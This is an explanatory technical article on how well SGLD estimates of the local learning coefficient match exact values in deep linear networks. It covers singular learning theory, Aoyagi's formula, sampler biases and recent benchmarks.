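# Testing SGLD estimates of the local learning coefficient against exact values in deep linear networks

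## What is the local learning coefficient, and how does SGLD estimate it?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy at a particular setting of a model's parameters, usually the weights of a trained neural network. Degeneracy is how much the parameters can vary while the loss stays almost the same. A low LLC means that a comparatively large region around the trained weights performs nearly as well as they do. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models where different parameters can give the same function. Neural networks are such models because swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, changes the parameters but not the output.

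Researchers use the LLC mostly to follow what happens during training. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) cites work in which changes in the LLC coincide with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour, in language models of up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true LLC of those models. Researchers estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that takes noisy gradient steps around the trained weights, and no theorem guarantees that the estimate is accurate for a neural network. The main large-scale case with exact values is the deep linear network (DLN), whose layers multiply by weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. In DLNs of up to 100 million parameters, the estimates came close to the exact values.

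### Degeneracy as a rate of shrinking volume

The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average error, measured by negative log-likelihood, of the parameters w on the n examples in the dataset. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the distribution the examples came from. The LLC is a property of the population loss, but only the training loss can be computed.

Take a parameter w* that minimises L within some small neighbourhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in that neighbourhood whose loss exceeds L(w*) by at most ε. As the tolerance ε shrinks to zero, the volume shrinks too, and it follows the law

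V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC at w*. The constant c does not matter in what follows, and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, mostly does not either. When m = 1, the logarithmic factor disappears.

Two losses in two parameters illustrate what the exponent measures. For L = w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross around them. Inside the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Reducing the tolerance ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor, but shrinks the cross's area by a factor of only about 10.

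The disc is an example of the usual case in classical statistics. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if a single parameter attains the lowest loss and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. Near that parameter, the loss is approximately quadratic. The low-loss region therefore extends a distance proportional to √ε along each of the d parameter directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Steeper curvature changes c but not λ. Models that fail either condition are singular, and their coefficients can be far below d/2.

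The LLC, λ, depends on how fast the loss grows away from a point as well as on how many directions are flat, so 2λ is not in general a count of the non-flat directions. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), which proposed the SGLD estimator, gives the example of the loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. A point on the line has one flat direction and an LLC of 1/2. The origin has no flat direction, but the loss near it grows only as the eighth power of the distance, so the nearby area where the loss is below a small ε is about πε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. The origin is therefore more degenerate than a point on the line, even though it is an isolated zero of the loss. Second derivatives cannot measure how degenerate the origin is, because they are all zero there and would also be zero if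 the loss grew as the fourth or twentieth power.

The LLC can also differ between parameters that fit the data equally well. In the cross-shaped example, every point on either axis has zero loss. Away from the origin, the loss behaves like w₁² near one axis and like w₂⁴ near the other, which gives LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4. In singular learning theory, the learning coefficient (without "local") is the smallest LLC among all parameters with the lowest possible population loss, which is 1/4 in this example. A formula for the learning coefficient therefore gives only a lower bound on the LLC at any given optimal parameter.

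### From free energy to an average loss

Measuring V(ε) directly is hopeless in a network with a million weights, since random points near w* would almost never land in the low-loss region. The practical route goes through a quantity from Bayesian statistics, the free energy. Restricted to a neighbourhood of w*, it is

F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior, the weighting of parameters before any data. The free energy is low when the neighbourhood holds many parameters that fit well. For large n,

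F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n,

up to smaller terms. The first part is the fit. The second part comes from the volume law: only parameters whose loss lies within roughly 1/n of the minimum contribute much to the integral, they occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n. Put λ = d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion that statisticians have long used to compare regular models.

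Lau and colleagues need some assumptions to apply this expansion to a single neighbourhood. The parameter w* must minimise the population loss there and be at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter nearby. The variance of the log-likelihood must also satisfy a technical condition. This condition holds automatically when some choice of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution, as when a DLN learns from data generated by a DLN with the same architecture. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

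The free energy is an integral over all the parameters and takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) replaces this integral with the average total loss nLₙ(w) over parameters drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w). The inverse temperature β weights the loss. At β = 1 the draws come from the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and at smaller β they spread to parameters with higher loss. Watanabe proved that the average falls as β rises and equals the free energy at exactly one β between 0 and 1. That β depends on the unknown true distribution, but for large n it approaches 1/log n (natural logarithm). With β set to 1/log n, the average is nLₙ(w*) + λ log n plus a random error. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) shows that this error is of order √(log n) in singular models and bounded in regular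 ones. In singular models, the error therefore grows more slowly than λ log n, but only slightly so at realistic n.

Subtract nLₙ(w*), divide by log n, and the estimator of Lau and colleagues appears:

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here E is the average over the draws near w*. The estimator measures how much the loss rises, on average, when SGLD moves the parameters around w* at a fixed temperature.

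The average of K, the excess loss over the minimum, determines the volume exponent λ. If the volume of parameter space with excess loss below K grows as K^λ, then the amount of parameter space at K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The sampling distribution multiplies this by exp(−nβK), which gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. The same integral is central to Watanabe's proof, where much of the remaining work deals with singularities and the randomness of a finite dataset.

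With a million data points, log n is about 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss during sampling exceeds the loss at w* by 0.01, the estimate is λ̂ ≈ 724. A regular model with a million weights would have λ = 500,000, so an estimate of 724 for a network of that size would indicate extreme degeneracy. Because the loss difference is multiplied by nβ, an error of 0.001 in the average loss changes the estimate by about 72.

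### The Gaussian pull and the SGLD update

The theory calls for draws from a bounded neighbourhood of w*. Lau and colleagues replace the hard boundary with a soft one, a Gaussian prior centred on w*. The sampler's target density becomes proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where the localization strength γ sets how strongly the prior pulls the sampler back. The choice has lasted: *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also uses a Gaussian in place of a sharp cutoff, with a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter.

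In a quadratic bowl, the exact LLC counts every curved direction as ½, however small its curvature. With the pull, a direction in which the loss has second derivative a contributes only ½ · nβa/(nβa + γ) to λ̂. With γ = 1 and a million data points, a direction contributes 1/4 if its curvature is 1/72,400, nearly ½ if its curvature is well above that, and almost nothing if it is well below. So with finite data and a nonzero pull, the estimator undercounts directions with small curvature even when there is no sampling error.

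SGLD, a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published in 2011, produces the draws. Lau and colleagues chose it because it is simple and fast enough for modern networks. Each step changes the parameters by

Δw = (ε/2) [−nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √ε η.

From here on, ε is the step size, not the loss tolerance in the volume law. The first term in the brackets is an ordinary gradient descent step, computed on a random minibatch and multiplied by nβ. The second is the Gaussian term, which pulls the weights toward w* like a spring. Outside the brackets, η is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each parameter at every step, which keeps moving the weights away from the minimum. The bracketed terms are scaled by ε/2, and the noise has variance ε. With that ratio, exact gradients and very small steps, the fraction of time the sampler spends in a region would match the region's probability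 under the target density, at least for well-behaved losses.

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Set β = 1/log n and start the sampler at w*.
2. Draw a minibatch and record its loss at the current parameters.
3. Compute the gradient on that minibatch, add the pull and the noise, and move.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically for thousands of steps.
5. Discard the burn-in, the early stretch in which the recorded loss is still climbing from its starting value.
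6. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

Each SGLD step takes about as much compute as a training step. The minibatch losses are noisy estimates of Lₙ(w), but they are not biased high or low, so averaging them removes most of the noise.

The subtraction in the last step is more likely to go wrong, because it assumes that w* is a local minimum. Cai (2026) shows in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* that if the loss is linear with gradient g, the estimator returns −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With γ = 1 and a million data points, a gradient of length 0.001 gives about −5,240, which cannot be an LLC because LLCs are always positive. Real losses curve, so this is an extreme case, but a checkpoint from the middle of training may well have a nonzero gradient.

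Imai's estimator does not need the reference loss. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² also gives λ, and shifting the loss by a constant does not change its variance. However, minibatch noise no longer averages out. It adds to the variance, and Cai has to evaluate the loss several times at the same parameters to subtract the noise's contribution. Slopes also still distort the estimate, which is +5,240 on the same straight slope.

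### Why the accuracy had to be tested

Watanabe's theorem applies to exact averages over a bounded set of parameters, in the limit of infinite data. SGLD approximates these averages from finite data, and uses a Gaussian pull instead of a bounded set.

The first departure from the theory is the pull. A Gaussian has nonzero density everywhere in parameter space, so the sampler's target is not confined to a neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues argue that Watanabe's proof extends to the pulled distribution and recovers some coefficient. They only conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC for suitable values of γ, and they leave the exact conditions to future work. Cai similarly points out that the result can be read as a local coefficient only if, among other things, the draws concentrate in the intended region, which a soft pull does not ensure by itself.

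SGLD's finite steps and noisy gradients can also distort the distribution it samples. Classical Monte Carlo methods correct the error from finite steps by testing each proposed move and rejecting some. According to Lau and colleagues, that test is usually either ineffective or too slow with minibatch gradients. SGLD omits it and has no other way to correct the distortion.

SGLD provably converges to its target under certain conditions, but Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the standard conditions fail for DLNs. Some of the theorems require a fixed limit on how fast the gradient of the log density can change from point to point. Others require an auxiliary function that has bounded second derivatives and dominates the squared gradient. Under either condition, the gradient can grow at most linearly with distance from the origin.

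In a network of N linear layers, each entry of the overall matrix is a sum of products of N weights, one from each layer. Squaring the error doubles the degree, so the training loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights (with probability one, since the top-degree terms could cancel for exceptional data). Its gradient has degree 2N − 1, so it grows linearly only when N = 1. A single layer is also the only case without degenerate minima, so the theorems don't cover any of the DLNs worth testing, which have two or more layers.

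The failure of a sufficient condition does not prove that the sampler fails, but Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite a negative result. A 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden implies that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. For example, with the loss w⁴, nβ = 72,400 and a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a sampler that strays past |w| ≈ 17 takes a downhill step so long that it lands further out on the other side, and the next step is longer still. A chain that starts at a minimum and runs for some tens of thousands of steps may never stray that far. This seems a plausible reason why local sampling works where the global convergence theorems do not apply, but it is not a proof. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the question as open, in particular what determines the region that a chain explores in practice. They note that convergence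 might be provable on a bounded parameter space, but their own experiments impose no boundary.

The remaining check is to compare SGLD's estimates with known values. Lau and colleagues began with two-parameter models, including one whose population loss is a multiple of w₁²w₂⁴, the cross from earlier with λ = 0.25. From 1,000 data points, SGLD gave an average estimate of 0.14 over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The No-U-Turn Sampler, which is slower and more careful, gave 0.19. Both estimates were low, which suggests that SGLD was not the only source of error, but ten runs with such a wide spread are weak evidence.

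Two-parameter models are a poor guide to models with millions of parameters. The only known general method for computing an LLC exactly is resolution of singularities, a construction from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. DLNs are the exception at large scale, because Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their exact LLC in 2024.

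## What are the exact learning coefficients of deep linear networks?

A DLN computes a single matrix product, W = W_N⋯W₁. If its hidden layers are at least as wide as its input or its output, it can represent the same functions as one layer of weights, but many choices of weights give the same function. For any invertible matrix O, replacing W₁ with OW₁ and W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, so every optimal parameter belongs to a continuous family of equally good ones. A single layer has only one choice of weights for each function, and its LLC is the regular value, d/2.

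The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, so the network multiplies its input by w₁w₂. The optimal parameters form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 if the true multiplier is 1, and the two axes, which cross at the origin, if it is 0. In both cases the LLC is 1/2 at every optimal point, but the multiplicity is 2 at the crossing. Crossings are common in larger networks. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya observe in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification* that the weights computing a given linear map usually do not form a manifold, meaning a smooth surface without crossings, though sometimes they do.

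### Why exact values are rare

The general method for finding exact LLCs is resolution of singularities. It changes variables so that, near each point, the excess loss is a product of powers u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)⋯ times a factor that is never zero. The change of variables also stretches volume by some factor |u₁|^(p₁)|u₂|^(p₂)⋯, and the LLC is the smallest value of (pⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). For the loss w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²) and stretches area by |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the value found earlier from the disc's area.

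Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of variables always exists, but finding one for a particular model is hard. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives some reasons. The singular points of learning models are not isolated, and a standard shortcut based on the polynomial's exponents fails for their losses. Algebraic geometers have also mostly studied the coefficient over the complex numbers, where its value can differ. Exact results exist for a few other families, including restricted Boltzmann machines and naive Bayesian networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an efficient algorithm for computing the learning coefficient of any two-parameter polynomial loss with rational coefficients.

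DLNs are easier because their loss is simple. Suppose the true function is multiplication by a matrix B. For inputs with a continuous, positive density, the population loss lies between two constant multiples of the sum of squared entries of W − B. Constant multiples do not affect the volume exponent, so the choice of input density does not affect the learning coefficient. A change of basis at the input and output turns B into a matrix with r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where r is the rank of B. The learning coefficient therefore depends only on r and the widths of the layers.

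### Aoyagi's theorem

Let the widths be h₀ for the input, h₁ to h_{N−1} for the hidden layers and h_N for the output. The data come from B plus Gaussian noise, and r is at most the smallest width. Define the excess widths Δᵢ = hᵢ − r. The formula uses only the narrower widths, whose indices form a set Σ with ℓ + 1 members. With S as the sum of Δᵢ over Σ, the set has to satisfy three conditions:

- Every excess width in Σ is smaller than every excess width outside it.
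- S ≥ ℓΔᵢ for every i in Σ.
- S < ℓΔᵢ for every i outside Σ.

Let a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Aoyagi's 2024 theorem then says that the learning coefficient is

λ = ½ r(h₀ + h_N − r) + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ Σ Δᵢ² + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

where the sum of squares runs over the indices in Σ. The last term is a rounding correction, which vanishes when ℓ divides S.

The conditions above follow Aoyagi's 2025 restatement. Aoyagi's third condition requires S to be less than ℓ times every excess width outside Σ, but Hitchcock and Hoogland require this only for the largest. Their weaker condition can admit a wrong set. With excess widths 3, 3, 4 and 20 and r = 0, it allows Σ to contain only the two 3s, which gives λ = 4.5. The correct set also contains the 4 and gives λ = 4. The error doesn't affect their experiments, because all widths there are equal and Σ always contains every index.

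The first term of the formula accounts for the rank-r part of the target. Rank-r matrices with the same shape as B form a surface of dimension r(h₀ + h_N − r), and the network has to match B along all those dimensions. The other terms are the learning coefficient of a smaller DLN with widths Δ₀ to Δ_N and a target of zero, so the difficult part is describing how matrices can multiply to zero.

### Three ways for two matrices to multiply to zero

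A network with two layers of width 2 has 8 weights, so a regular model of this size would have λ = 4. If the target is zero, then r = 0, all three excess widths are 2, ℓ = 2 and S = 6. This gives a = 2, so the rounding correction is zero and λ = 36/8 − 12/4 = 3/2.

The product W₂W₁ can be zero because W₁ = 0, because W₂ = 0, or because both matrices have rank at most 1 and W₂ maps every output of W₁ to zero. Each possibility gives one component of the optimal set. *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero* (Koncki and Rimányi, 2025) lists the components' codimensions as 4, 4 and 3. A component's codimension is the number of weights minus its dimension. In the last component, a rank-one W₁ has three degrees of freedom and a W₂ that makes the product zero has two more, so the component has dimension five out of eight. This component is the largest, and half its codimension is 3/2,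 which matches the formula.

At a point where W₁ = 0 and W₂ is invertible, changing W₂ slightly leaves the product at zero, while changing any entry of W₁ raises the loss quadratically. W₁ has four entries, so the LLC is 4/2 = 2. This is a third higher than the value from Aoyagi's formula, even though the network has the lowest possible loss, because the formula gives only the lowest LLC among all parameters with that loss.

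The same thing happens at a more realistic size. Two layers of width 100 have 20,000 weights, so d/2 = 10,000. Suppose the true rank is 50. The first term of the formula is ½ · 50 · 150 = 3,750. The excess widths are all 50, so S = 150, and the remaining terms give 22,500/8 − 7,500/4 = 937.5, for a learning coefficient of 4,687.5. At a point where W₂ is invertible, however, W₁ must equal W₂⁻¹B. This fixes 10,000 weights, so the LLC there is 5,000. A perfect estimate at that point would look 6.7% too high when compared with the formula.

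### Local values from the ranks of partial products

Finding the exact LLC at an optimal point requires knowing which components pass through it. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) describe this in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* by grouping parameters that differ only by a change of basis at the input, the output or between layers. Two parameters belong to the same group exactly when all their partial products, such as W₁, W₂W₁ and W₃W₂, have the same ranks. A change of basis does not alter the LLC, so these ranks determine it.

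The rule is simplest when every layer has the same width h. The layers could each have rank h, but their product has rank r, so together they have to lose Δ = h − r ranks. Each component of the optimal set corresponds to one way of dividing this loss. Layer i loses eᵢ ranks, where the eᵢ are whole numbers, none negative, that add up to Δ. The codimension of the component is

r(2h − r) + ½(Δ² + Σ eᵢ²).

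For the width-2 network, the divisions (2, 0) and (0, 2) have codimension 4, and (1, 1) has codimension 3. For the width-100 network of true rank 50, both layers have rank 75 in the largest component. Its codimension is 7,500 + ½(2,500 + 1,250) = 9,375, which is twice the learning coefficient of 4,687.5.

A component passes through a given point if none of its partial products loses more ranks than the corresponding partial product at that point. The LLC at the point is half the smallest codimension of the components passing through it. Suppose W₁ has rank 90 and W₂ has rank 60 in the width-100 network. They have lost 10 and 40 ranks, so (10, 40) is the only division that fits. Its codimension is 9,600, so the LLC is 4,800. If both layers instead have rank 60 and their product still has rank 50, the even division (25, 25) also fits, and the LLC drops to 4,687.5.

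Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove the global version of this rule, that the learning coefficient is half the codimension of the whole optimal set, by matching their formula with Aoyagi's. They expect the local version to hold but leave it to future work. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the local version as a theorem for equal widths without giving a proof.

Much of it follows from two general bounds. In any model, the LLC at an optimal point is at most half the local codimension, and by definition it is at least the learning coefficient. If the largest component passes through a point, these bounds are equal and the value is certain. This is true wherever all the layers and partial products have rank r, because every component passes through such a point. Elsewhere the bounds still limit the LLC to a range, which is 4,687.5 to 5,000 in the width-100 example. Individual cases can also be checked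 directly. At the point with ranks 90 and 60, small changes to the weights alter the product in 100 · 90 + 100 · 60 − 90 · 60 = 9,600 independent ways, which confirms that the LLC is half that number, 4,800.

Computing the local values takes much more computation as networks grow. Hitchcock and Hoogland list the components through a point by solving a series of integer optimisation problems, and the number of components rises quickly. A rank loss of 50 can be divided among five layers in 316,251 ways.

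The global and local values are equal when r equals the smallest width. If all widths are equal, every layer is then invertible at every optimal point. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the optimal set is a single smooth surface even if the widths differ, as long as r equals the smallest one. The LLC is ½ r(h₀ + h_N − r) at every optimal point. With two layers of width 100 and a target of rank 100, it is 5,000 everywhere. This is half of d/2 because each optimal point lies in a 10,000-dimensional set of optimal points.

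### More layers, lower coefficient

In the codimension formula, adding layers lowers the minimum of the sum of eᵢ², because the sum is smallest when the layers share the loss of rank evenly, and with more layers each one loses less. The table gives learning coefficients for networks of width 100.

| Layers | Weights | d/2 | λ, true rank 0 | λ, true rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
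| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 | 4,687.5 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 | 4,437.5 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,525 | 4,387.5 |

Once there are at least as many layers as ranks to lose, each layer loses at most one rank, and adding more layers does not change λ. If the true rank is 100, no rank is lost and λ is 5,000 at any depth. Even when depth lowers λ, which is the minimum of the local values, it does not lower the LLC at every point. In the ten-layer network with a target of zero, the learning coefficient is 2,750, but the LLC is 5,000 at a point where one layer is zero and the other nine are invertible.

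Hidden width also has a limited effect on λ. In a two-layer network with two inputs, two outputs and a target of zero, widening the hidden layer from 2 to 3 raises λ from 3/2 to 2, and widening it further leaves λ at 2. A DLN can therefore have very many weights and a small learning coefficient.

### A mild kind of degeneracy

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call DLNs "mildly singular" because their learning coefficient is half the codimension of the optimal set, the highest value possible for a set of that size. The learning coefficients of other models can be well below this bound. In the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴, the axis w₂ = 0 has codimension 1, so the bound is 1/2, but the LLC there is 1/4 because the loss is so flat around the axis.

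DLN losses can be very flat too, but the flatness does not lower the coefficient any further. With a target of zero and all weights at zero, the loss of an N-layer network grows as the 2N-th power of the distance, so a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/2N) has loss below ε. There are Nh² weights, so the ball's volume is proportional to ε^(h²/2), the same exponent as for a single layer. The components of the optimal set that pass through this point give a lower exponent whenever h and N are both at least 2, and they set the LLC. Recovering the exact values in DLNs therefore shows that a sampler can handle large, intersecting sets of optimal parameters, but not that it can handle a loss so flat that the LLC falls below half the codimension. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that this limits how far results from DLNs carry over to other models.

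## How closely do the estimates match, and how much depends on the settings?

Lau and colleagues proposed the estimator in August 2023 and checked its values only in models with two parameters. They mainly wanted it to rank parameter settings correctly, giving the more degenerate of two settings the lower estimate. Furman and Lau (2024) added the DLN test in February 2024, in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) combined the two papers in *The Local Learning Coefficient* for AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics.

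### The two-parameter tests

Each model in the 2023 tests multiplied its input by a product of powers of w₁ and w₂. The true multiplier was zero, and the data were 1,000 noisy points. One of the models was the cross from earlier, for which SGLD's estimate was too low. Two others used only one of the weights, which makes the LLC 0.5. For these two, SGLD's estimates averaged 0.45 and 0.47 over ten repetitions, and the No-U-Turn Sampler's averaged 0.41 and 0.43.

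SGLD probably did better here because two errors partly cancelled. The estimator subtracted the training loss at the true parameter, but the best fit to 1,000 noisy points differs slightly from that parameter and has a lower loss. In a regular model, this lowers the average estimate by a fraction 1/log n, even with perfect sampling. For n = 1,000, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.43, which is about what the No-U-Turn Sampler gave. SGLD's finite steps push the estimate back up, and at the step size in these tests, 0.0005, they should raise the average to about 0.47. With ten repetitions, each average is uncertain by about 0.04, so the results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

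An appendix to the 2023 paper also contains the smallest possible DLN, although Lau and colleagues do not present it as one. It multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and has a target of zero. The exact LLC is 0.5, but SGLD gave 0.32 and the No-U-Turn Sampler gave 0.33. Most of this gap comes from the logarithmic factor in the volume law, since the multiplicity is 2 where the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0 cross. With 1,000 data points and γ = 1, even an exact average over the population loss would give only 0.37. The correction is small in absolute terms, so it hardly matters in a network whose LLC is in the thousands.

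The ordering test used the earlier loss, which is zero along a line and also at the origin, where it is more degenerate. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was lower at the origin than on the line, which is the correct order.

### The first test on large DLNs

Furman and Lau generated random DLNs in six size classes, drawing the number of layers and the width of each layer at random and filling the matrices with Gaussian weights. They then reduced each matrix to a random lower rank with probability one half. They used each network to label its own dataset, with inputs drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 and no noise in the outputs. The true weights therefore had the lowest possible training loss, which avoids the reference error of the 2023 tests. They started SGLD from those weights with minibatches of 500 and γ = 1, and used only the last 10% of the steps for the estimate.

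| Weights (order of magnitude) | Layers | Widths | Data points | Step size ε | Steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
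| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed the values from Aoyagi's formula in all six classes. Furman and Lau plot the errors but do not state an average. They repeated the comparison at weights found by 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and report that the estimates remained accurate. This test is closer to ordinary use, where nobody knows the true weights and the sampler has to start from the weights where training stopped.

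The match is only approximate evidence that the estimates are accurate, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among the optimal parameters, while the sampler started at a random one. At the earlier point where the true LLC is 6.7% above the formula's value, an estimate 6% too low would look almost perfect. Furman and Lau note this distinction and say they expected the two values to be close but did not know.

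Some runs also diverged and were left out of the comparison. The number of runs per class also depended on the available compute, so the 54 runs in the largest class do not mean that 46 diverged. But Furman and Lau tuned the settings once per class, not for each network, and the plots show only the networks whose chains did not diverge under those settings.

Furman and Lau also followed small DLNs through training. A DLN that starts from very small weights tends to learn its target one rank at a time, and its loss plateaus between drops. The weights on a plateau are not at a minimum, so the estimator does not strictly apply. Furman and Lau therefore relabelled the inputs with the network's current outputs, which makes the current weights optimal for the new labels. The estimate rose each time the loss fell to a new plateau. They used only 100 SGLD steps per estimate and did not compare these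 estimates with exact values, so the experiment tests only whether the estimator detects a change in rank.

### How each setting biases the estimate

A single curved direction is enough to show most of the biases. Suppose the loss has second derivative a along it, and let h = nβa + γ. If the gradients are exact and the chain starts at the minimum, the expected contribution of this direction to λ̂ after t steps is

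½ · (nβa/h) · [1 − (1 − εh/2)^(2t)] / (1 − εh/4).

The correct contribution is ½. The factor nβa/h reflects the undercounting caused by the Gaussian pull. The factor in square brackets starts at zero and approaches one as the chain spreads out from its starting point. The denominator makes the estimate too high when the steps are large. In the 2023 models with one active weight, εh was about 0.29, which raises the contribution by 8%. Once εh exceeds 4, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the loss grows until the computer returns NaN ("not a number"). Minibatch noise adds to the spread, and its effect also grows with the step size.

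Furman and Lau call the step size the most important setting. The steepest directions limit how large it can be, and the sampler then needs many steps to spread out along directions with little curvature. The factor in square brackets is approximately 1 − exp(−εht), so the step size and the number of steps matter through their product. In the 100-million class this product was only 0.001. With a million data points, a direction with a = 0.01 would reach just over half of its full contribution by the end of the run. The pull at γ = 1 would reduce the same direction's contribution by about 0.1%.

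Chains that are too short therefore give estimates that are too low. In 2023, Lau and colleagues found that 100 steps were too few for a network with 1.9 million weights trained to recognise handwritten digits, and the estimates kept rising as they lengthened the chain towards 1,000 steps. Burn-in matters because including the early losses in the average would also lower the estimate.

The pull had little effect in the large DLNs. Along a perfectly flat direction, noise alone moves each weight by about √(step size × number of steps), which is 0.03 in the 100-million class, while the Gaussian prior with γ = 1 would allow a typical displacement of 1. These chains therefore stayed local mainly because they were short and took small steps. This partly answers Hitchcock and Hoogland's open question about what determines the region a chain explores, at least for these runs.

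Longer runs or larger steps give γ more influence. In the 2023 toy models, a chain with γ = 0.0001 wandered far from w*, where the loss and degeneracy can differ. With γ = 10,000, the pull toward w* overwhelmed the gradient of the loss. Cai varied the width of the allowed region for the loss u²v², again the smallest DLN with a target of zero. When the region was very narrow, the estimate no longer rose or fell steadily with its width. Cai attributes this to an interaction between the pull, the local slope, the step size and incomplete exploration, whose effects could not be separated in the experiment.

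### A benchmark with exact local values

In 2025, Hitchcock and Hoogland published a benchmark, revised in 2026, that removed the uncertainty about the reference value. They gave all layers of a network the same width and constructed optimal parameters whose LLC they could compute. Some were special parameters, where every layer and every partial product has the same rank as the target, which gives the lowest possible LLC. For the others, called generic parameters, they drew the rank of each layer at random. They used special parameters in four size classes of networks, from 100,000 to 100 million weights, but generic parameters only in networks of about 10,000 weights, because computing exact local values for larger networks took too much computation.

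To avoid testing only matrices of zeros and ones, they applied random changes of basis, which do not alter the LLC. Each change stretched by factors between 0.61 and 1.65, to keep the weights numerically manageable. Each sampler ran on 100 problems with a million data points, 50,000 steps, 90% burn-in and γ = 1.

Four of the five samplers modify plain SGLD. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD divides each weight's step size by the recent magnitude of its gradient, and AdamSGLD also averages the gradients over time. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum.

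Plain SGLD was accurate at generic parameters, but at special ones its estimates were consistently too low and varied more. Network size does not explain the difference, because Hitchcock and Hoogland compared both kinds of parameter in the same small class of networks. Larger steps did not help much, because more of the runs failed numerically. The larger networks showed the same trade-off at special parameters, where a significant fraction of SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes that brought its average error close to zero.

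All five samplers reached an average error near zero at some step size, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. If a sampler's estimates are too low at small step sizes and too high at large ones, they will be correct somewhere in between, and a user without an exact value cannot tell where. The width of the range of good step sizes matters more. The RMSProp and Adam versions had the widest ranges, and their errors also varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clear at 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

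They also ranked networks by LLC better, and over a wider range of step sizes. Both samplers began to rank networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This suits using the LLC to follow training.

Slow diffusion could explain why plain SGLD estimates are too low at special parameters. The earlier network, with ten layers of width 100 and a true rank of 50, has a learning coefficient of 4,437.5. At a special parameter, ordinary curved directions account for 3,750 of this, and the remaining 687.5 comes from a 50-by-50 block of zeros in each layer (after a change of basis). Changing one block has no effect on the product while the others are zero, so the loss barely responds until noise has moved all ten blocks well away from zero.

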